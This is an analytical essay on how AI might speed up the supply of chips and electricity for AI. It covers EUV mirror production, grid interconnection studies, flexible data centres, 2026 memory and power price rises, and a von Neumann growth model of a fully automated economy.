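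Making parts for EUV lithography machines may be harder to speed up. All lenses absorb EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors, and only Zeiss makes these mirrors to the required precision. Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, according to ASML's annual report for 2025, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Zeiss works on each high-NA mirror for months and checks it in a vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tons. The first building of Zeiss's latest expansion opened four years after groundbreaking.

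Zeiss denies that it will hold ASML back, and an executive said it can meet rising demand and expand further if necessary (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). But van Gerven adds that Zeiss has limited the supply of EUV machines twice before. The second time, during the pandemic, ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. ASML's October forecast of a shortage makes Zeiss's confidence harder to accept, though ASML did not blame Zeiss for the shortage.

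Growth of 30% a year would double the annual output of EUV machines in just over two and a half years. The number of wafers printed on EUV machines can grow faster, because ASML also sells upgrades that speed up installed machines. Demand for upgrades was strong in the third quarter, when service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion. An upgrade needs no new building and often few new parts, so better engineering, by people or AI, could add capacity here much sooner than anywhere else in the supply chain.

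### Very large fabs

The largest new project of 2026 is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment* reports that the companies have committed $16.8 billion, that the total could reach $119 billion, and that they plan more than 100 million square feet of space and 3,000 workers. That is $5.6 million of initial investment per worker, so even a fab with an ordinary workforce has automated most of its production. *Elon Musk's Vision* (Kachru, 2026) adds that the chips are intended for Tesla's robots and SpaceX's data centres in orbit. If those robots later helped to build fabs, Terafab's chips would contribute to making more chips.

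*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips. If Terafab takes the 24 months typical of American fabs, it will not start regular production before the second half of 2028. Neither company has run an advanced fab before. ASML was nearly fully booked for 2027 by July, so a newcomer without orders would have to wait for EUV machines however quickly it finished the building.

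Established companies are expanding at a similar scale. TSMC's American commitments could reach $300 billion, according to Zuhair. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that memory makers plan to open several "mega fabs" in phases over the coming years.

### Where more intelligence would save time

| Step | Time or effort now | What AI could reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
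| Computing a mask | A night to two weeks | Nearly all of it | Making the mask |
| Developing an etching step | About 100 test recipes | The number of tests | Etching and measuring each test wafer |
| Passing a wafer through the fab | 3 to 4½ months | Waiting for machines | Processing at each step |
| Building an EUV machine | 15 to 22 weeks | Testing, delays | Assembly and alignment |
| Making a high-NA mirror | Months | Repeated corrections | Shaping and measuring |
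| Building a fab | 12 months to over 2 years | Design, permits, coordination | Construction, installing machines |

A simulator can replace an experiment only where its predictions are accurate enough, and making them that accurate takes measurements. Kanarik and colleagues expect this problem to persist in process engineering, because each new process needs data close to its own target, where small interactions between settings start to matter. AI that chose tests better would need fewer of them, but it would still need some, and the last few would take as long as they do now.

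A slow physical step delays production but doesn't necessarily limit its volume. If a mirror takes six months to make, Zeiss can still double its output by doubling the number of machines that shape and measure mirrors, once it has built those machines and the rooms to hold them. Robots could help build the machines and rooms, as well as fabs. McKinsey Global Institute attributes the higher productivity of Asian construction workers largely to longer hours, and robots could work around the clock.

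## AI in building and running power supply

Chips can't run without power, and a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. AI could help by making electricity cheaper or available sooner. Getting power sooner is usually worth far more to AI developers than getting it at a lower price.

### Cheaper power and earlier power

Electricity makes up about 7% of the cost of compute, so making it 20% cheaper would cut that cost by only about 1.4%. But servers waiting for power still age and tie up money. Based on Epoch AI's figures, this costs a one-gigawatt data centre about $100 million a week, so a six-week wait costs as much as a year's electricity.

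If the servers would otherwise sit idle for a year, the delay would cost $5.1 billion. The site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so over six years of operation that cost comes to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ignoring interest, the operator could pay 20 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8 for all six years and be no worse off than if it had waited.

Few developers would leave servers in boxes for a year. They would send them to another site or delay the order, and lose only the profit they could have made in the meantime. Earlier power also matters only where power is the bottleneck. Parker (2026), writing for Nvidia in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, says power has become a defining constraint on AI infrastructure in the United States. But the energy research firm Enverus expects EUV lithography capacity to limit the supply of AI chips. If chips are the tighter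 limit, faster grid connections would mostly produce data centers that have power but no chips to use it.

### What a new power plant takes

The investment bank Lazard publishes yearly estimates of the unsubsidized lifetime cost of electricity from new American power plants. Its 2026 estimates are $40 to $98 per megawatt-hour for large solar plants, $51 to $129 for combined-cycle gas and $175 to $255 for nuclear, according to Utility Dive. Solar with batteries starts at $61, up from $50 a year earlier, according to TaiyangNews. Lazard (2026) describes a "speed-to-power era" in which value goes to whoever delivers capacity fastest.

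| Part of the project | Solar with storage | Gas | Nuclear | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Panels and batteries, the largest cost | Turbines, with long waits | Reactor and heavy components | Design and factory output, slowly |
| Construction labour | Repetitive outdoor work | Skilled trades | Skilled trades for many years | Robots, scheduling |
| Finance | Large, because nearly all costs come first | Smaller, because fuel is paid for as it burns | Very large, because building takes years | Only by shortening the project |
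| Permits | Local land-use rules | Air quality, pipelines | Safety licence | Drafting and review |
| Grid connection | Studies, then new lines | The same, unless the plant is on site | The same | Studies, and how many new lines are needed |

*The Rise of AI*, by NCEA, a research group critical of renewable energy policy, forecasts that gas turbines and engines will meet most of the new demand over the next two to five years, and that new reactors and long power lines will take five to ten years. Lazard expects wind, solar and storage to supply most of the capacity added soon, because developers can build them quickly.

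Finance is a large cost that AI can reduce only indirectly. When an owner borrows at 5% over 20 years, nearly two-fifths of the total repayment is interest. For a reactor, interest also builds up before the plant earns anything, so faster construction is a good way to make nuclear electricity cheaper. At a 7% rate, with spending spread evenly over ten years, interest adds 45% to the cost by the time the plant opens. With five years of construction, it would add 20%, and the finished plant would cost 17% less.

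### Robots on solar farms

The power company AES developed Maximo, a robot that lifts solar panels and places them on their supports. Four of these robots, working in parallel, have installed 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, a large solar and battery complex in California. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that crews using them installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. These figures come from the company, and the 24 is a peak rate. Bellefield's electricity goes to Amazon's data centres and operations, so this is a small but complete example of a technology helping to produce its own input.

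Faster panel placement barely reduces the cost of a solar plant. Suppose a panel produces 600 watts, an hour of labour costs $60 and the plant costs $1 per watt. Placing panels by the usual method then costs about 0.8 cents per watt. The robots would save less than half of that, or roughly a third of 1% of the cost of the plant, not counting the cost of the robots. AES advertises 50% less time and 50% less cost, but this can only refer to installing the panels. Even if the whole saving reached a data centre's power bill, compute would become only about 0.02% cheaper.

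Robots could matter more if a shortage of workers held up construction. According to CleanTechnica (2026), AES expected the United States to be installing 50,000 panels an hour by 2035. Maximo now installs more than one panel per minute, but at one per minute, reaching that rate would take more than 800 robots working at once. Expansion has been slower than AES hoped. When the robots had installed about 10 megawatts, the company planned for them to help build up to 5 gigawatts over the following three years. Even at Bellefield, the robots installed only about 15% of the second phase, Oitzman reports. Maximo's chief commercial officer told PV Tech that most deployments of such robots are still small tests, often of a single machine.

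### Studies for grid connection

Before a power plant can connect, the grid operator has to check whether it would overload any lines or disturb the voltage. Engineers build a model of the grid, add all the proposed plants and calculate how power would flow. They then choose upgrades to fix any overloads and calculate again. Each developer learns what its share of the upgrades would cost, and some drop out. That changes the flows, so the engineers may have to repeat the study for the remaining plants.

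Software has made parts of this work much faster. In a letter to grid operators, Rosner, a member of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, described a program called SUGAR that took 10 days to reproduce a large study that had taken nearly two years manually, with largely similar results. SUGAR is not a language model. Its developers drew on methods for simulating integrated circuits, according to ESIG (2025), so it descends in part from the tools that Intel's engineers used in the 1970s.

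MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, then used SUGAR for live studies. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) found that MISO took about 90 days to finish the first phase for projects that applied in 2023, compared with more than two years in earlier rounds. Some of that gain may have come from having fewer projects, 351 compared with 778 the year before. SPP, MISO's western neighbour, cut the time to build its starting models from 12 weeks to two.

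Despite this, Campbell and colleagues find no strong evidence yet that plants get connected faster. MISO's three-phase process should take one year but has been taking three or four. In 2026, MISO postponed its unfinished rounds every month up to the report's publication in June. Developers fear that the quick first-phase results contain errors that later phases will have to correct. They must use these results to decide whether to stay in, and MISO now charges those that leave. Errors in the first phase could therefore drive out good projects.

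The grid operator PJM, which serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, is trying HyperQ, an AI tool. Google's Tapestry project developed it to help check large volumes of application data. In August 2026 PJM accepted 715 projects with a total capacity of 201.5 gigawatts for a round of studies that should take one to two years. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says PJM will evaluate HyperQ's effect during this round.

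PJM's previous round is a natural baseline. Its three main studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). If software had cut each to ten days, the round could have ended up to 14 months sooner. Queue length is a poor measure of progress, however. S&P Global (2026) reports that PJM's active queue shrank from 424 gigawatts to 31 by June, but withdrawals and new rules can shorten a queue even when no plants are connected.

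### Nuclear licences

A reactor developer has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its design is safe, and the application can run to thousands of pages. In a test in March 2026, an AI tool from the start-up Everstar converted a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of a licence application. The Department of Energy (2026) says this took one day, while a team would typically need four to six weeks. The tool also listed missing information.

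The 208 pages were one chapter, and nobody submitted them to the NRC. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert judged the result comparable to a "Revision 0" document, or first draft. The comparison also leaves out the time experts need to check and correct the text. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, studies a similar use for existing plants, which need licence amendments for some changes.

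AI could also help the regulator with its review. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) projects that a system developed at Argonne National Laboratory could shorten reviews by 65% and reduce the labour they require by up to 77%, but adds that adoption would require political will.

Reviews have become faster for reasons other than AI. The NRC planned 27 months for the construction permit of TerraPower's first plant, in Wyoming, and took 18. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews and better management with cutting up to eight months from such schedules. If AI cut an 18-month review by 65%, the developer would save about a year. That is valuable, but modest for a project that takes five to ten years. It would also save little interest, because most borrowing comes after the permit.

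### Geothermal heat, fusion and forecasts

Geothermal developers lose money when they drill and find no usable heat. In December 2025 the American company Zanskar announced that its AI models had helped it find a hidden geothermal field in Nevada, with no hot springs at the surface, and that test wells had confirmed the heat. Better prospecting could prevent a lot of wasted drilling, but one success isn't enough to show how many wells the models save on average. A developer with a confirmed field also still needs permits, a power line and a plant, and Enverus lists the turbines used with moderately hot water among the industry's tightest bottlenecks.

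AI has had impressive results in fusion, though they are further from supplying power. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator, then let it control the magnets of a real fusion device in Lausanne. It held the plasma in several shapes, which normally takes several separately designed controllers. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used AI at a device in San Diego to predict an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. Both experiments addressed obstacles to fusion, but no fusion plant sells electricity, so they have not yet affected the price or supply of electricity.

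Forecasting has been in commercial use for longer. DeepMind reported in 2019 that predicting the output of Google's wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by about 20%, because Google could promise deliveries in advance. This gain was measured against selling without advance promises, so any decent forecast would have produced part of it. The wind farms produced no more energy, but forecasts can save fuel because grid operators keep fewer gas plants running in reserve when they are more certain of the wind.

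### Data centres that cut demand at peak times

Grid planners normally assume that a large customer will draw its full power when the grid is under the most stress that year. Most of the time, the grid has spare capacity. If a data centre could reliably cut its demand during the few hours when the grid is under stress, it might be able to connect before anyone builds new power lines and plants.

E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* describes a Duke University estimate that the American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand with little new capacity if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption. The average cut would last 1.7 hours. For a one-gigawatt site, losing 0.25% of its computing would cost about $21 million a year, while leaving its servers idle for a year would cost $5.1 billion. Tyler Norris, who wrote the estimate, now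 works at Google. Spare capacity across a region doesn't guarantee that the lines to a particular site have room.

Several trials have tested whether AI computing can be this flexible. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of software from the start-up Emerald AI on 256 graphics processors in Phoenix. The software slowed the processors, paused jobs or gave jobs fewer processors. During two periods of peak demand in May 2025, it held power use 25% below the average load for three hours. It met its power targets in all 33 experiments, and no job fell below its agreed level of service.

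Those agreed levels gave the software a lot of room to slow jobs. In one of the four test mixes, 20 of 32 machines ran jobs that could lose up to half their speed over several hours, and only six ran jobs that the software could not slow at all. The researchers had also measured in advance how each job responded to less power. Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that customers who need instant answers may not accept any slowdown, and suggest moving those customers' work to other regions.

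A trial in London in December 2025 was harder. The jobs started at random, and the grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent some of their 22 requests without warning. The cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. It also held reductions of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) reports that the most important jobs kept 98.8% of their performance during the long reductions. But the cluster drew only 130 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site would be more than 7,000 times as large. In both trials, the jobs were chosen for the test rather than submitted by paying customers.

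Google has used the method on a larger scale. Its data centres cut demand in three grid emergencies in Omaha in 2024, according to Latitude Media. By March 2026 it had agreed to provide American utilities with one gigawatt of such flexibility (Terrell (2026), *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*). Google does not disclose the exact terms, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner any of its sites got power. A 96-megawatt data centre in Virginia, which its backers present as a template for flexible sites, was due to open in the first half of 2026 (S&P Global (2025)).

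The main obstacle may be contracts. A planner can avoid building a new power line only if the data centre is certain to cut its demand when asked. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) finds that utilities and developers have begun to trade flexibility for faster connections but still lack common rules. In Britain, customers with a "non-firm" connection can get power sooner, but the grid company may cut them off completely during faults, usually without compensating them. Emerald AI's trials reduced power by at most 40%, so a data centre with such a connection would also need batteries or generators, or would have to stop work.

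### Paperwork and construction

AI has so far helped most with calculation and drafting, but many power projects are delayed for other reasons. In PJM, 51 gigawatts of projects have signed connection agreements but are not yet online, and PJM says that many are not being built or are waiting for state permits and equipment. MISO attributes about 40% of delays after an agreement to the companies that own the transmission lines, 18% to regulation, 11% to problems with contracts to sell the power, 8% to supply chains, and the rest to economic or other causes. Many projects fail at an earlier stage. At least 30% of large American wind and solar projects proposed between 2018 and 2023 were cancelled during siting, largely because of local opposition and zoning. AI can write a better application, but it can't make a county board want a solar farm, and opponents can use it to write objections.

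Faster studies may also just shift the wait to a later stage. If every project in a region gets its results a year sooner, they will all try to order transformers and hire line crews a year sooner, but transformer makers and line crews will have no more capacity than before.

AI could still plausibly save years, because some later delays result from slow studies. For example, developers often have to renegotiate their power contracts because the queue took so long, and faster studies would prevent some of that. MISO and SPP have also been using the new tools to clear old backlogs, so the gains may appear only in rounds that start on time.

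More importantly, better analysis can make some construction unnecessary. California's grid operator reports that it has made room for about 21 gigawatts of new plants by using automatic schemes that respond to a fault within moments, for instance by disconnecting a generator. It therefore doesn't need to build extra lines for those rare events. These schemes don't depend on AI, but finding where they are safe takes a lot of modelling, and the operator is starting to reach the limit of how complex they can be. AI could search many more combinations of schemes and check how they interact. Flexible data centres avoid construction in a similar way.

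Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new plant needs two years of studies, one year for permits and two years for equipment and construction. Cutting the studies to three months would bring power 21 months sooner, and halving the time for permits would save another six. The project would then take two years and nine months, including the two years for equipment and construction. To get power much faster, developers would need faster manufacturing and construction, or a way to use existing lines and plants.

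## What AI demand has done to chip and electricity prices

AI developers' orders have grown faster than chipmakers and power companies can add capacity, which takes years. During 2026 the contract price of ordinary memory chips roughly tripled. A technology can make an input cheaper to produce while driving up its price by buying so much of it. The price reflects both effects, so although an input loop should make inputs cheaper, the increase alone doesn't rule one out.

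### Two effects in one price

Suppose buyers would want D times as much of an input as before if its price had not changed, while the cost of producing it has changed by a factor c. Let ε be the percentage by which producers raise output when the price goes up 1% relative to cost, and η the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price goes up 1%. The price q that balances supply and demand, measured against its old level, is then given by

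ln q = (ln D + ε ln c) / (ε + η)

In a hypothetical case, AI doubles the demand for chips, production gets 20% cheaper, and the elasticity of demand, η, is 0.5. In the first year the factories are full and the elasticity of supply, ε, is only 0.2, so the price rises 2.5-fold. Once producers have had time to build, ε might be 5, and the price would be 7% below its original level with the same demand and costs. The price during a shortage is therefore almost no guide to production costs.

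Price and quantity have risen together, which suggests that demand has grown. A fall in supply would have raised prices but reduced the quantity sold. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Memory

The clearest price record is for DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) both report figures from the research firm TrendForce.

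| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract price |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | About +80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About +40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (estimates) | +10% to +20% |
| First quarter of 2027 (forecast) | +5% to +10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 (forecast) | +3% to +8% |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 (forecast) | 0 to +5% each |

If these forecasts hold, DRAM will cost three to four times as much at the end of 2027 as it did in early 2026. In its base case, TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028, according to Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

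Memory now accounts for a large share of spending by the companies that build data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash, the memory that keeps data without power, would make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by 9% in 2027. That now looks too extreme, because TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. The new forecasts imply that total memory sales will grow by 56% in 2027, whereas the August figures implied that the cloud companies' spending on memory would more than double.

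Even at memory's 2026 share of spending, the rise in its price is large enough to outweigh most of what AI has saved in chip design. The average DRAM contract price for the year was about twice the first-quarter price. If all the memory the cloud companies bought had followed that price, the same equipment would have cost nearly a quarter less at first-quarter prices. This overstates the effect, because they buy some of their memory under long contracts and because the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips is priced separately. But the smaller circuits in OpenAI's Jalapeño chip could have saved the company at most about 10%.

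Buyers of phones and computers are paying more too. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity. It expects phone makers to ship 14% fewer phones in 2026 and 12.6% fewer in 2027, and the average price to rise by about 29% and then by 16.5%, to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The average is rising partly because there will be fewer cheap phones. IDC expects the number of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Making fewer phones frees memory for servers, so AI developers have been able to get more of it without waiting for new fabs, but the same memory can't be freed a second time.

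Sellers' behaviour also affects the price. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments, and that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with data centres' growing use of memory unless the forecast refers mainly to the supply left for other buyers. But a few companies make nearly all DRAM, so some of the price may be profit margin rather than production cost, as with the coal owners of the Tyne and Wear.

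### AI processors

The price of renting AI processors fell and then rose. Amazon cut its on-demand price for machines with Nvidia's H100 by over 40% in June 2025. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving machines with the slightly newer H200 by about 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour for eight processors. These are one company's list prices, and large customers negotiate their own.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing performance per dollar of AI chips was improving by about 30% a year. In a balanced market, the rent on an existing chip should therefore fall by nearly a quarter each year, because a newer one does the same work for less. If the rent rises instead, demand has raised it by more than newer chips have lowered it.

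Memory prices can offset some of it, however. EconoTimes reports TrendForce's 2027 price range for the newest high-bandwidth memory as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, the memory for a processor with 288 gigabytes would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

### Electricity and the equipment that supplies it

*The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's November outlook, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. Total data-centre use would grow by about 16% a year but still make up only around 3% of the world's electricity use in 2030. The strain is local, with planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeding what the grids there can support. The agency does not expect developers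 to build all of them.

Prices for power equipment rose well before 2026. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that large transformers cost 77% more than in 2019. NextEra, an American power company, said that a gas plant it had built for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would cost about $2,400 per kilowatt in 2025. For a one-gigawatt data centre with its own gas plant, the difference is $1.6 billion, or about 4% of the data centre's cost.

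The price of electricity capacity has risen sharply at PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The price per megawatt per day was $28.92 for the year starting in June 2024, $269.92 for the year starting in June 2025, $329.17 for 2026, and $333.44 for 2027. The last two prices were at a cap, so they understate the shortage.

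The higher price is a burden for households but will add little to AI developers' costs. At $333.44 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of capacity costs $122 million a year, up from $11 million at the old price. The increase is 1.3% of the $8.5 billion annual cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

### How much of the rise in power prices is due to data centres

PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–26 capacity auction without existing or expected data centres. Capacity would have cost $9.3 billion (63%) less than the actual $14.7 billion. This is probably the best estimate of the immediate effect, but it keeps the supply of power plants fixed. With much less demand over the previous decade, owners would have closed more plants and built fewer, so the price would have fallen by less. PJM had changed its rules on how much capacity each type of plant could offer, which also raised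 the price.

Ryan Wiser and colleagues, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, found the opposite effect when they compared changes in retail electricity prices across American states between 2019 and 2024. States where electricity use grew tended to have smaller price increases. Most of the cost of a grid is fixed, so additional customers share the cost of existing lines. Wiser and colleagues attributed the largest increases to spending on networks, damage from storms and wildfires, the price of gas and, in some states, rules on rooftop solar.

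These results are compatible because a new data centre spreads fixed costs when the grid has spare capacity, but forces everyone to bid for scarce plants when it doesn't. The study's result may not hold after 2024, when its data end, because the first high capacity price didn't reach PJM customers' bills until June 2025.

Fuel can explain most of the national rise in wholesale electricity prices in 2025. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average price rose from about $38 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $47. Over the same period, natural gas rose by about $1.30 per million British thermal units (BTU), largely because of a cold winter and growing exports. An efficient gas plant burns nearly seven million BTU per megawatt-hour, so its fuel costs rose by about $9 per megawatt-hour, as much as the wholesale price did. Prices rose more near data centres. Bloomberg News found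 in 2025 that they were up to 267% higher in some nearby areas than five years earlier, though the increase looks larger because the pandemic had made gas and electricity unusually cheap in 2020.

### Whether high prices are bringing in supply

Companies have responded to the high prices, but much of the new capacity arrives in 2027 or later. The turbine, transformer and DRAM plans in this table date from 2025 or early 2026.

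| Input | Planned expansion | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | Industry output up 25–30% | 2027 |
| DRAM | Micron's new fab in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML's output up 30%, perhaps 30% more | 2027, then 2028 |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova from 20 to 24 gigawatts a year | 2028 |
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy's new plant in Virginia | 2028 |

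New suppliers are also appearing. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, has turned its engine design into a power turbine and sold 1.2 gigawatts of these turbines to the data-centre builder Crusoe. Chinese firms are starting to make high-bandwidth memory.

Flash memory may be the first chip market where prices fall. Kwon reports that TrendForce expects contract prices to slip by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall for all flash products from the second quarter. This is partly because of new output and partly because Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders. They did so in part because they can't get enough processors to go with the storage, so the processor shortage is helping to lower flash prices.

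Manufacturers are investing cautiously, though. TrendForce expects flash makers to spend $29.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2027, up 26.7% but only 7% of their forecast sales. They remember earlier booms that ended in a glut. TrendForce also says companies in the supply chain are reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because of uncertainty over American policy and the financing of smaller cloud companies. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease until late 2028. Producers who believe that forecast should build now, but they might wait if they expect prices to fall in 2028.

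High prices can also pay for research. DRAM and flash sales should reach about $1.57 trillion in 2027, according to TrendForce's figures. If memory makers put 5% of that into research, they would spend nearly $80 billion. The entire chip industry spent about that much in 2022, assuming it put its usual 14% of sales into research. But memory makers may prefer to pay the money out to shareholders, and part of a sudden increase in research spending would go to higher salaries for the same engineers.

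### Plenty of power, few chips

China is a test of whether cheap and abundant energy can make up for scarce chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in the country. It estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's chip sales to infer which processors the site probably contains. The three operating buildings have about the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and about the same as the world's largest site had in August 2024.

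A shortage of chips, rather than of power, keeps Horinger small. It draws an estimated 170 megawatts (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*), so a site with the computing capacity of Colossus 2 would need about 2.4 gigawatts at the same efficiency. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. But the larger site would also need about 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C processors, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 of them to all its customers by March 2026. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

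One site is a small sample, but the national figures are worse for Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that its total output of computing capacity is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The comparison shows how poorly energy substitutes for chips, since an operator with abundant power can run less efficient processors but still needs enough of them. The chip shortage comes largely from American export controls, so the comparison can't show how an unrestricted Chinese industry would do.

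Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, make the more optimistic case that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap. This could become true as chips get less scarce. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Spare power would then be worth more, although Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times.

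### What this means for the loop

In the price model, the own-use share m is negative during a shortage once it includes the demand channel. Suppose again that a 1% cut in the price of AI raises orders for chips by 1.5%, but that each additional 1% of orders now raises chip prices by 0.5%. Then m is −0.75, and with chips at 60% of the cost, the loop gain is −0.45 and the multiplier is 0.69. An advance that would have halved the price of AI cuts it by only 38%. For memory in 2026, the loop has therefore probably limited the fall in the price of AI, because AI's own demand raised chip prices by more than its use in designing and making chips lowered them.

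High prices should slow the loop less as new capacity arrives, because they depend on how slowly supply responds. Solar panel prices started falling again in this way after the silicon shortage of 2008. Rising prices are also weak evidence about the research side of the loop. AI could already be making chip engineers far more productive, but this wouldn't affect memory prices until a fab had room to make their designs. If production costs fell, chipmakers' profit margins would widen before their prices dropped.

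The price of DRAM over the next few years will be a reasonable test. Suppose that without the boom it would have fallen 15% a year, reaching 61% of its early-2026 level by early 2029. To match that, the price would have to fall by 80 to 85% from the level forecast for the end of 2027. A smaller fall would mean that three years of AI demand had left memory more expensive than it would otherwise have been.

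## How fast a fully automated industry could reproduce itself

A shortage of chips or power lasts until someone builds more factories and power plants, which takes people as well as money. If AI and robots could do all of this work, the number of factories would no longer depend on the number of workers. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that such an economy could double its output about once a year with existing American production methods.

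### Von Neumann's growth rate

Binder starts from input-output tables, Leontief's records of what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. He came within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's article summarising the series. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

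The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the self-reproduction rate from such data. This rate is how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. In an invented economy with two industries and no wear, machine builders need $100 worth of machines, plus $20 worth of energy a year, to make $100 worth of new machines a year. Power companies need another $100 worth of machines to produce that energy. The economy therefore owns $200 worth of machines and makes $100 worth a year, so it can grow by 50% a year if it splits the new machines equally between the industries.

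With many industries, the condition for steady growth is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the output of each industry, Ax is the materials and energy they use up, Dx is the capital needed to replace what wears out, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Von Neumann's rate is the highest g that some mix of industries can sustain.

The same data give a payback time for each industry, which is how long it must run to produce as much of its own product as was used to make its capital. In the example, a power plant produces $20 of energy a year and contains $100 of machines, which took $20 of energy to make, so its payback time is one year. No economy that depends on such plants can grow faster than 100% a year. The example economy grows at only half that rate because building machines also requires machines.

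### An economy without workers

Binder used the 2017 American tables, which cover 398 industries and are the most recent detailed set. He assumed that robots and computers replace every worker and that no other technology improves.

In Binder's model, a robot body costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and replaces about four people. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre. Binder relies on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that basis, an eight-processor server replaces 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply.

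The table shows the economy's doubling time in years as Binder adds costs and delays one at a time. He expects the doubling time of an automated economy to fall between those in the last two columns.

| Added assumption | Machines used as now | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
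| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment waits a month, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

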